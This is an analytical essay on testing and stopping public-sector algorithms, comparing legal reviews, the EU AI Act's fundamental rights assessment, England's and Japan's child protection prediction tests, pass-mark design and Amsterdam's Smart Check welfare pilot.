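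The main legal difficulty was with building the model, more than with using it. Deciding whether someone on sick leave needs a meeting is part of NAV's job, and the law gave it reasonably firm support for using a prediction to help with that decision. It was less certain that NAV could train a model on the records of large numbers of people who had previously been on sick leave. NAV had collected those records to handle each person's own case.

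Teams tend to ask whether they can legally use the finished system, but they may have copied thousands of files to train it before anyone asks whether the copying is legal. A legal review should cover development and use separately, with development reviewed first.

The sandbox gave guidance, but the decision about the model remained with NAV. When the project ended, NAV still said it wanted to use the model. The case is therefore good evidence that an early legal review can find a serious obstacle, but weaker evidence than Gladsaxe of a final refusal.

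### The AI Act's new duty

The EU's AI Act adds an assessment of fundamental rights for many high-risk AI systems. Under Article 27, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do one before they put such a system into use. As Blijden and colleagues summarise it, the organisation has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
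- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many systems in welfare, policing and migration. As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply to them. Dutch organisations can already prepare with the revised IAMA, which marks the questions that correspond to Article 27, according to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026).

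Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the organisation must give up the system. The organisation must send the results to a supervisory authority, but it does not need that authority's permission to go ahead. The duty to assess falls on the organisation that uses the system. If that organisation is buying a finished product, the assessment comes before use but well after the system was built.

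### Are the questions early enough?

All of this supports the common objection that impact assessments assume the organisation will build the system and only help it do so more carefully. Canada's questionnaire produces a list of duties for running the system. The Dutch flowchart sends a rejected design back for improvement. Organisations interviewed by Blijden and colleagues said they had often hardly discussed why they wanted the algorithm before the assessment began. By then, they said, it could be too late for a meaningful discussion because the algorithm already existed. Some compared assessing an algorithm already in use to overdue maintenance.

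The usual argument for asking questions early is that stopping a project costs least at that stage, and there is good reason to believe it. The fishing vessel team in Chappidi and Singh's survey, for example, stopped before building anything. The organisations that Blijden and colleagues interviewed found that the IAMA had more effect on systems still in development, when they could change more.

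But the reply works only for questions that a team can answer early. One outside developer in the Dutch pilots complained of a "catch-22", because many issues are not yet clear enough to answer in a preliminary phase. For example, nobody can know how accurate a model will be for different groups before the model exists. If an organisation asks every question at the start, it will get guesses, and under the Canadian rule for unknown answers those guesses will favour the project. If it waits until the team can answer everything, it will already have spent the money.

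The sensible solution is to split the assessment. The sponsor should have to state in writing, before it receives any development money, what problem it wants to solve, what legal authority it has to build and to use the system, whether reliable data exist, and why a simpler measure would not be enough. An official outside the project should then decide whether it may continue. Rotterdam's short scan serves a different purpose, since it determines whether a project needs a full assessment, not whether it should go ahead.

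Such a gate should also take only days, since it requires just a few pages on purpose, law, data and alternatives. The full Dutch assessments took from a week to a year and a half. Questions about accuracy, unequal errors and how staff use the output can wait until there is a system to test.

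## Setting conditions and testing on past cases

An organisation with a working model can test it on closed cases, which affects no family and costs much less than a pilot. In 2020 researchers in England tested child protection models this way, and in 2024 evaluators in Japan tested a national tool that the government had spent years developing. The models did badly in both tests. Only the English researchers had set a numerical pass mark beforehand, so comparing the two cases shows what a pass mark adds.

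### England: eight predictions and one pass mark

Michael Sanders, who ran What Works for Children's Social Care, wanted a public test because nobody outside the councils could tell how well their predictive tools worked. He argued in The MJ's *talk about machine learning* that this secrecy could harm families, or at least waste a lot of money, and that simpler analysis would often work just as well.

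The study, by Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, took 18 months and used three to seven years of records from four councils. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all, and each prediction started at a point where a social worker decides whether to intervene. One prediction covered children whose cases social workers had closed with no further action. The model had to predict which of them would be referred again within 12 months and then be put on a child protection plan or go into care.

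The researchers used four versions of the models. Some included the text of social workers' reports and some did not, and some learned only from older cases, as a model in real use would have to. By the time a council uses a model, its forms, staff and policies may have changed since the files the model learned from. If researchers mix all the years together before splitting the files into training and test cases, the test hides this problem. (Four versions for each of eight outcomes would make 32 models, but CYP Now gives results for 24 and does not explain the difference.)

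None of the 24 models reached the pass mark of 0.65 in average precision, and on average they missed four in five of the children at risk. Adding text improved some predictions and made others worse. Sanders told Community Care that this surprised him, because his earlier research in a single borough had found a large benefit from text. He thought the likely reason was that record systems, working methods and staff had changed over time, and that the wording of the records had changed as a result. More cases might have improved just over half of the models, but older records probably would not have helped.

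### Why ten models passed on AUC

A score of 0.65 is much easier to reach in AUC than in average precision. Random scoring gets 0.5 in AUC, so a model needs to gain only 0.15. In average precision, random scoring got only about 0.02 to 0.17 in this study, depending on the outcome. To reach 0.65, a model must score about 4 times as high as chance for the most common outcome and more than 30 times as high for the rarest.

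An AUC of 0.65 means that the model ranks a child at risk above a child not at risk about two times in three. In a list of 1,000 children with 20 at risk, each of the 20 would on average have about 340 safe children ranked above them. A social worker could not use such a list to decide whom to visit. Ten of the 24 models did better than this, so most failed even the easy test. If the researchers had chosen their measure after seeing the results, they could have reported those ten models as successes.

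### How far the English result goes

On average, about 40% of the models' flags were right, compared with 2% to 17% for cases picked at random. In advice that CYP Now published, What Works for Children's Social Care suggested that practitioners ask whether a tool's predictions are "really any better than guessing". That is harsher than the figures support, and the children the models missed are a stronger objection.

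Neither CYP Now nor Community Care reports a comparison with social workers' own judgement. A model that identifies one in five of these children could help social workers if they would have identified only one in ten at the same point without it, but it would mostly hinder them if they would have identified half.

The outcomes are imperfect too, because they partly measure what the service did. Professionals decide whether a child goes on a protection plan, so a child whose abuse nobody noticed counts as not at risk, and a child whose family got help in time can count as a false alarm. Comparing a model's scores with these outcomes is still better than asking people whether the scores look right.

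The Association of Directors of Children's Services replied in its *Comment* that the study had not asked whether such approaches could ever work in this setting. The researchers had acknowledged this. They had tested their own models on four councils' records, using the techniques of 2020. But a council deciding whether to deploy a tool needs to know whether that tool works, not whether prediction could ever work. Sanders said the burden was now on anyone who believed in these tools to publish how effective they were.

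Some evidence suggests that one team's modelling was not at fault. Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*, a campaign page, quotes the researchers comparing their findings with those of 160 other teams. Those teams, in an American project, tried to predict six life outcomes from almost 13,000 pieces of data about each child in some 4,000 families. The best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model's.

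No council was about to launch any of the 24 models, so the study did not stop a project. Its influence on other councils is hard to trace. The Department for Education responded that it expected more councils to use machine learning in the coming years, and *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, a government call for evidence, acknowledges "limited information" about what they use. Staff might have resisted even a model that passed. In a poll of 129 social workers for the study, only 26% supported the most popular use, identifying families for early help, and 34% thought social care should not use predictive analytics at all.

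### Japan: 100 cases from ten authorities

The Japanese tool was for a more urgent decision, whether to take a child into temporary custody. Child consultation centres, the local offices that handle reports of abuse, can generally keep a child for up to two months. They took children into custody in 29,860 abuse cases in fiscal 2022. In fiscal 2024 the country's 236 centres handled 223,691 abuse consultations, according to 日本時事新聞's *児童虐待の相談対応22万3691件、初めて前年度を下回る* (2026). In 2023 about half of the child welfare officers had less than three years' experience.

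After a series of child deaths, Japanese ministers decided in March 2019 to speed up work on an AI tool for judging how urgent a case is. The project cost about 1 billion yen from 2021 on, including specifications, prototypes and evaluation. In an early plan, the health ministry hoped the tool would help inexperienced staff in particular, but listed as a known problem that the AI's judgement differed from the instincts of veteran staff.

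Developers trained the tool on about 5,000 abuse records. Staff filled in a 91-item form, which covered details such as whether the child had injuries and how the parents behaved. The tool then returned two scores between 0 and 100, one for the need for custody and one for the risk that the abuse would recur. Each score came as a range, with the five items that had influenced it most.

The prototype was almost finished by March 2024, but its accuracy was in doubt, and the government wanted a proper test before releasing it. Nomura Research Institute, a consulting firm, ran the test and described it in *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025), a report on how the centres should use digital technology.

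Ten local authorities each supplied between 8 and 14 closed cases, 100 in total. They selected the cases by type of abuse, the decision about custody, whether custody followed, and the child's home circumstances. Staff then re-enacted the emergency meeting at which a centre decides on custody. Someone presented the case as if it were new to the others, and the group agreed on an answer to each item and entered it. The evaluators timed this and asked senior staff whether the scores matched their own view of the case.

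| Senior staff's opinion | Custody score | Recurrence score |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 5 |

(The five unclear recurrence scores are the remainder after subtracting the published figures from 100.)

The *Yomiuri* newspaper said in its headline that the tool had made mistakes in 60% of cases. That figure combines scores that were too low with scores that were too high or too vague. The 41 scores that were too low are the most worrying, because they could lead an inexperienced officer to leave a child in danger.

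Most of the errors came from the form. Officers ticked the same item for bruises or cuts whether a child had a light scratch or many old and new bruises. The form had no item for a child's fear of a parent, and severe weight loss from neglect did not count unless it passed a fixed cutoff. The form also left out reasons for lower risk, such as grandparents who could take the child in, which made some scores too high.

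Nomura concluded that more training data or a better algorithm would not make the tool accurate enough, because it did not receive the necessary information. Adding more items would have lengthened an already long form. The tool also seems to have done best in clear cases, where staff needed it least. More than half of the custody scores that senior staff accepted were high, in cases with plain signs of danger such as serious injuries or a child who refused to go home. In cases where staff hesitated, the range was sometimes too wide to help.

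### Three conditions and no numbers

Nomura's report sets three conditions for releasing the tool nationwide.

| Condition | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Useful scores | Both scores show "a certain" accuracy | Failed. Senior staff doubted 63 of the custody scores and 51 of the recurrence scores |
| No missed risk | No high-risk case gets a low score, even in a few instances | Failed. 41 custody scores were too low, some of them far too low |
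| Workable in practice | Staff can use the tool in time and without much extra work | Mostly met, though many thought it too slow for the most urgent cases |

"A certain accuracy" is too vague to be a pass mark, because an evaluator could apply it to 40% or to 90%. The condition on missed risk is closer to a pass mark because it allows no exceptions, but it does not define a high-risk case or a low score. The condition on workload sets no time limit, and entry times varied so much between centres that Nomura relied largely on what staff told it.

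The conditions appear in the same report as the results, with no date showing when they were written, so a reader cannot rule out that the evaluators chose them to fit the results. In this case it hardly matters, because a tool that scored 41 of 100 children too low would have failed any sensible test. But suppose senior staff had accepted 80 of the scores and considered 5 too low. Supporters could have cited the 80 and opponents the 5, and undated conditions would not have settled the argument.

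### From the panel to a different tool

A panel of six, chaired by social welfare professor Hiroyuki Suzuki, advised on the results. Its members included a manager from Tokyo's child consultation centre. The panel first met on 30 September 2024, almost four weeks before testing ended. The agenda already included the test results and a draft recommendation on that year's development work. At the second meeting, on 11 November, the panel discussed further results and the functions of a different tool, which would transcribe and summarise interviews.

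So the panel was considering a replacement about six weeks before the agency announced its decision. In Kishimoto and Kudo's simpler account, the agency set up the panel because the 100-case test had gone badly. The early results may well have been bad enough to justify looking for alternatives, but the dates make it hard to conclude that the completed test, rather than something earlier, led to the decision.

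The panel concluded that the agency should postpone the national rollout. In late December 2024 the agency told its committee on child abuse prevention that centres were unlikely to use the tool and that it could lead them to wrong decisions. It therefore postponed the release. The decision became widely known only in March 2025, when the *Yomiuri* reported that the agency had shelved the tool. *Lessons from a Japanese fiasco on AI tool for child abuse detection* (Sakamaki, 2025) described the decision as a delay.

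Both descriptions are partly right. The agency still wanted AI to help with custody decisions, but it wanted a system that learns from written records instead of ticked boxes. By Nomura's reasoning, a better algorithm alone would not be enough to bring back the version the centres had tested.

In the short term the agency turned to reducing the time spent on paperwork. An earlier time study at eight centres had found that officers spent between 31% and 60% of their working time on investigation and preparing documents. Under Nomura's plan, a tablet would record an interview, transcribe it and produce a summary for the officer to copy into the case file. A supplementary budget for the same fiscal year included money for a national tool with speech functions. After the 2020 study, Claudia Megele, who chaired a network of senior social workers in England, had similarly suggested that councils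 automate case chronologies and information sharing. NWAG's *Artificial Intelligence AI in case recording* has since reviewed how English children's services use AI to write up their cases.

Transcription is less risky than scoring children, but it needs its own test because a summary that leaves out a bruise could mislead a custody meeting too. Transcription may also lead back to risk scoring. Nomura described interview records as an important future resource, because an AI system trained on them might support more complex casework.

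In January 2026, the Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement (Goods & Services)* invited bids for putting "nationwide unified tools utilizing AI" for the centres on the government's cloud system, under a contract running until the end of March 2027. This is probably the successor transcription system, whose budget item had almost the same name. The notice is evidence that the agency was paying for development, but not that any centre uses the result.

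### Opinions and outcomes as yardsticks

| | England | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 24 research models | One national prototype |
| Cases | Three to seven years of records from four councils | 100 selected cases from ten authorities |
| Yardstick | What happened to the case later | Senior staff's opinion of the score |
| Pass mark | 0.65 average precision, set beforehand | Three conditions without numbers |

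The Japanese test had the weaker standard of comparison of the two, because staff gave their opinions after seeing the score and knew how their own centre had handled the case. The form they used to describe each case also asked what had happened afterwards. A manager who had taken a child into custody, and later learned how bad things were at home, would naturally consider a score of 30 too low.

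Staff also complained that there was no agreed way to read the scores. Kishimoto and Kudo explain that when a separate tool in Mie prefecture gave a figure of 39% for a girl who later died, it meant that staff had taken the child into custody in 39% of similar past cases. The early plan for the national tool included the same kind of indicator. Read this way, a score of 39 can be correct even for a child who did need custody, because it means that staff took roughly four in ten similar children into custody. An opinion about a single case cannot show whether such a score is right, so an evaluator has to collect many cases with scores near 40 and check whether staff took about 40% of those children into custody.

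Asking senior staff was a reasonable test. The tool was supposed to give new officers something like a veteran's judgement, so disagreement with veterans counts against it. Outcome data are also incomplete, because nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who went into custody. The evaluators could have improved the test with little extra work by having managers from another authority rate each file before anyone ran the tool.

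The selection of cases also limits the results. In fiscal 2022, about 14% of abuse consultations led to custody. If the authorities submitted a larger share of severe cases than that, low scores would be more common in the test than in ordinary work, so the 41% should not be read as the tool's error rate across Japan. Choosing many severe cases is reasonable when the aim is to find missed risk, but the evaluators then need to report them separately.

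### How to write a pass mark

A pass mark needs five parts: a measure, a level, a comparison, a sample size, and a statement of what happens if the system fails. The team should write all five down before anyone runs the test. If the organisation is buying the system, it should include them in the purchase documents. The University of Oxford's workshop summary *Automating analysis* reports that Laura Carter of the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that councils define their success criteria as part of procurement.

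It is easy to misreport how well a model performed. The Oxford summary presented the English pass mark as 65% accuracy. In the study, three in five of the model's flags were wrong. Rights for Children appears to use the study's figures, but says the model wrongly flagged three in five of the children who did not need help, which would be many more children. Community Care found that Somerset council had reported a "success rate of 95%" for a children's services algorithm. That figure is meaningless without a definition, because a model that flags nobody can score as high when the outcome is rare.

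It is safest to write the measure as a fraction, with the numerator and denominator in words. For a tool that flags cases, the team should measure precision and recall at the cutoff staff will use. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) also proposes measuring precision at the model's decision threshold, and giving some weight to whether performance stays stable over time. Average precision is better for comparing models at an earlier stage.

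**Level.** The right level depends on what staff do after a flag. Let *b* be the benefit of a correct flag and *c* the harm of a wrong one, in the same units. Flagging does more good than harm on average when precision is above

*c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a flag leads to a phone call, and finding one child in danger is worth 19 needless calls, precision has to be above 1/20, or 5%. If it leads to a home visit, and the service would accept four needless visits for each child found, precision has to be above 1/5, or 20%. If a needless removal from home is as bad as leaving a child in danger, precision has to be above 50% for removals. People will disagree about these ratios, but they can argue about them openly, which is difficult with a figure like 0.65 that has no stated connection to any action. The service also has to set a minimum for recall, or a tool could pass by flagging only the most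 obvious cases.

A tool can meet the required level of performance and still be worse than the organisation's current method. The team should test that method on the same cases, along with a very simple alternative such as counting earlier referrals. If the tool is being compared with staff judgement, staff should see only the information available at the time, without the tool's score or the outcome.

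A randomised trial can test whether staff decide better when they have a score in front of them, which past cases cannot show. *Better Together?* (2025) describes one such trial, a field experiment in which child protection teams could consult a risk score for a random selection of the families reported to them. An organisation that wants this evidence has to plan for it in the pilot.

**Sample size.** For a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a percentage is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed proportion and *n* is the number of cases behind it. For recall, *n* counts only the cases truly at risk, not all the files. Suppose a tool must reach 50% recall and it finds 55 of 100 children at risk. The margin is about 10 points, so the true recall could be as low as 45%. If it finds 220 of 400, also 55%, the margin is about 5 points and the lower end is just above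 50%. When 5% of cases are at risk, a sample needs about 8,000 files to include 400 of them.

A rule that allows no missed cases, like the Japanese one, needs even more cases to test. If a tool misses none of *n* severe cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A tool that misses none of 100 severe cases could therefore still have a miss rate of about 3%. Across the 29,860 custody cases in fiscal 2022, that would be about 900 children. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the evaluators would need about 3,000 severe cases without a miss. It is more honest to set a very low maximum miss rate than to require zero misses, and to collect enough cases to test it.

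If the rule doesn't cover what happens after a failed test, one failure often leads to another test, and repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a useless model has a 5% chance of passing and a team tries 24 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Models built from the same records are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. The rule should limit the number of attempts and require fresh cases for each one.

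For a tool that prompts a home visit, the finished pass mark might look like this:

> We will test the tool on 8,000 referrals that were not used to build it, from the most recent year with known outcomes. At the chosen cutoff, at least 20% of flagged children must have gone on to a protection plan within 12 months, and the tool must have flagged at least 50% of all the children who did. The lower end of the 95% interval for each measure must meet its threshold. With the same number of flags, the tool must also find more of these children than our current screening form. If it fails any of these tests, we will stop development and publish the result within a month. The team may test one revised version, on new cases.

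With about 400 of the 8,000 children at risk, a tool would need a recall of about 55% and a precision of about 23% to pass the test.

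## Piloting on real applicants in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to help decide which benefit applications it should investigate. After some fixes, Smart Check did well enough on past cases to reach a pilot, unlike the English and Japanese tools. In 2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 real applications. It sent more people to investigation than before and wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, so the city stopped.

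Outsiders can check much more of this case than usual, because the city shared its code, documents and the results of custom tests with Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. Most of the figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and most of the project's history comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

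### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can send a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

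The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. One internal document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main purpose, since people who are overpaid benefits have to repay the excess. A model that flagged only the most obvious errors could have met the targets for investigations while preventing little debt.

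The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity.

Leaving out such details does not make a model neutral. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warns that other inputs, such as income, can stand in for them. Smart Check used information about income, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register.

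The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations and gave each new application a risk score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigations department. The past investigations were a poor sample of ordinary applicants because they covered people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

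### Approval from experts, opposition from recipients

The city carried out a data protection impact assessment, the Dutch fundamental rights assessment (IAMA) and several other reviews. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented them, opposed the experiment. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more, but did not persuade its members. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

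The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud and can leave people in debt. But the objection did not depend on how well the model worked, so the city could not have answered it with test results. The council's advice led the team to reduce the number of inputs, removing age among others. The city still decided to go ahead, and the council stopped taking part.

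Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, also objected in writing. He thought the project was fundamentally a bad idea, however carefully the city tested it. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the city was informing them instead of asking for a vote.

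### Four measures of the same bias

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model. They ran it on applications from the previous year, and staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results showed heavy bias against migrants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
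| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model would flag about 346, of whom 137 needed no investigation. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would flag about 530, of whom 177 needed none. The false positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants in the group) was therefore about 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants. But the false discovery rate (the share of flags that were wrong) was higher for Dutch applicants, at 39.6% compared with 33.3%. A critic could use the first measure to show bias against migrants, and a defender could use the second to show the opposite.

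The city decided to equalise the false positive share because officials were most concerned about the harm of investigating someone without cause and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. The choice is reasonable for a system whose flags lead to home visits. If 177 out of every 1,000 people in one group face a needless investigation, compared with 137 in another, the first group bears more of that harm even if the model's other flags on them were right.

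The false positive share still understates how often the model flagged people who needed no investigation, and how much that differed between groups. Dividing the share by the false positive rate shows that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. The model flagged 26% of these Dutch applicants and 44% of these non-Dutch applicants. The non-Dutch rate was therefore 70% higher, compared with a 29% difference in the false positive share.

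These percentages also imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7%, so the table probably describes past investigation files more than ordinary applicants. The difference between the two groups may itself contain bias, because staff decided which cases to label as needing investigation.

No choice of measure would have removed the conflict. For any group:

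share flagged × false discovery rate = share needing no investigation × false positive rate

The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the fraction of those flags that are wrong. It also equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who needed no investigation. If the model flagged both groups equally often and its flags were wrong equally often, the same share of each group would be wrongly flagged. The false positive rates could then be equal only if the same share of each group needed no investigation. Those shares were 53% and 40%, so the false positive rates would have to differ unless the model made no wrong flags.

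The equation rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. The equation therefore does not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. The trade-off did appear in Smart Check, where the gap in false positive rates narrowed after the city's correction and the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially.

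### The caseworkers were biased too

The city also checked whom its caseworkers had wrongly flagged, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Overall, Lighthouse Reports considered the first model more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers.

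This comparison gave the city a realistic standard. A model with some bias might still have been an improvement if it was less biased than the staff and did not simply move the burden to another group.

### Reweighting the old files

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each old file counts in the model's training.

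Suppose the files cover 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. The team can assign these weights:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled worth investigating | 40 files × 1.25 = 50 | 60 files × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not labelled | 60 files × 0.83 = 50 | 40 files × 1.25 = 50 |

Both groups now appear to need investigation half the time. An input that mainly distinguishes the two nationalities no longer helps the model predict the label, so the model relies on it less. The numbers are invented, but the city adjusted the weights of the same four groups in the same directions.

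On the data the city had, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of false positives, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the results as permission to continue.

However, the team corrected only for nationality. Men still had more wrong flags than women. Parents who cared for children full-time already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap widened after reweighting. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

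De Zwart had warned that a model can treat migrants fairly on average and still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, unfairly. This is hard to rule out with a small test. Dividing people by sex, nationality, parenthood and two other yes-or-no characteristics gives 32 groups. With 1,600 applications, each group has an average of 50 people, of whom perhaps only a handful are wrongly flagged.

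### What happened in the pilot

The city planned to start the pilot in March 2023. Its register entry gives April to July as the pilot period, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. No one could lose their benefits because of a flag alone. One enforcement officer checked whether the flag was justified, a second carried out an investigation if it was, and someone from a different department made the final decision. But because the pilot used real applicants, a wrong flag could now lead to someone being investigated.

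The city wanted to know whether the model was free of bias and whether it detected problem applications better than caseworkers. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center gives a threshold the model had to meet on either question.

In the pilot, the number of investigations rose, although a central aim had been to reduce it. The applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. Bias also returned, in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

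The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. It does not mention the pilot's results, so a reader could conclude that Amsterdam gave up a fairer and more accurate system for no reason.

### A cutoff for the wrong population

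Investigations probably rose because the cutoff of 0.56 was too low. Lighthouse Reports found many more wrong flags relative to missed cases in the pilot than before. The model had been trained on files in which more than half of the people needed investigation, but the city then used it on ordinary applicants, few of whom needed it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a score of 0.56, the cutoff, means a 56% chance that an application needs investigation in a set of files where half do. The odds are then 56:44, or about 1.27:1. If only 7% of ordinary applications need investigation, the starting odds fall from 1:1 to 7:93. Multiplying 1.27 by 7/93 gives odds of about 0.096, so an applicant just above the cutoff would have about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To keep the chance at 56%, the city would have had to raise the cutoff to about 0.94.

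The exact result depends on assumptions that may not hold. The model's scores may not have been true probabilities, and 7% is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, not the share that needed investigation. But a team can find a fault this large without investigating anyone, by running the model on a month of ordinary applications and comparing the number it flags with the number that caseworkers sent on.

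Raising the cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have removed the new bias. Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause for the reversal. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the model was used on applicants who differed from those in the old files. The error counts may also have been biased, since staff decided which flags were wrong. If staff were quicker to accept a flag on a migrant, the model would appear to make fewer mistakes about migrants. The pilot was also small, so the reversal may have been due to chance.

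Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 90 of the men and 110 of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. The 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.94 to 1.59, so the true rate for women could be anywhere from slightly lower than the rate for men to more than 50% higher. With groups of equal size, the city would need roughly 400 wrong flags in total before a gap of 22% was clearly more than chance, each on an applicant who had done nothing to deserve it. A longer pilot would have measured bias more precisely, but it would also have exposed more applicants to any bias in the model.

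### The missing comparison group

The published accounts conflict on what caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

Based on the register entry, both could be partly right. Staff handled every application, but only after the model had sorted it. Enforcement officers checked the ones it flagged. Income staff dealt with the rest and could still refer one for investigation. An officer who knows that the model has flagged an application is not judging it independently, so these checks cannot show which applicants the caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

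The city could still compare the pilot with its caseworkers' figures from earlier years, but applicants, rules and staff can change from year to year. If investigations found problems at the same rate in 2023 as before, the model might have been no better than the caseworkers, or it might have been better in a year with fewer mistakes to find.

A comparison group would have avoided this problem. The city could have assigned applications at random, half to the model and half to caseworkers who did not see its scores. Investigators would have handled flagged cases from both halves without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. They would also have checked a small random sample of the unflagged applications in each half, because otherwise the city could not have learned what the model or the caseworkers missed.

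With 1,600 applications, this design could have shown whether the model flagged more applications than caseworkers did. Caseworkers who flag 7% would have sent about 56 of their 800 applications to investigation. If the model had sent 100, the difference would have been too large to attribute to chance. Bias would have been much harder to compare, because if half of the caseworkers' 56 flags were wrong, the city would have had only 28 wrong flags to divide between men and women, or between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A city that wants to know whether a model is fairer than its staff needs a larger sample, and it should work out how large before the pilot starts.

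### Who stopped it, and when

After the pilot, team members were uncomfortable about continuing to test on real people. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others did not think this was necessarily a reason to drop the model, and wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. They expected it to be hard to win support for the extra time.

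In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the member of the city's executive responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." A few months later he explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. "Enormous bias" overstates the evidence. The pilot had failed to show that the model was fair, but it had not established how unfair the model was, so De Koning's wording was more accurate.

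The political risk was considerable. The cabinet had resigned in 2021 over the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. Rotterdam had suspended its own welfare model after using it on real recipients. On 30 October 2023, weeks before Groot Wassink's announcement, Amsterdam's city council received studies that found discrimination and racism within the city's organisation. An anonymous message had made similar allegations about the department that handles welfare. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the council, describes the studies and the message but does not mention Smart Check.

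The city still supported using algorithms in general. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), its reply of 10 October 2023 to a report by the local audit office, the executive called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary. It argued that a well-designed algorithm could be more objective than staff, and promised that high-risk algorithms would in future need its approval. Groot Wassink, a member of the executive, stopped this project about six weeks later. Both the test results and the politics favoured stopping, so it is hard to say which decided the matter.

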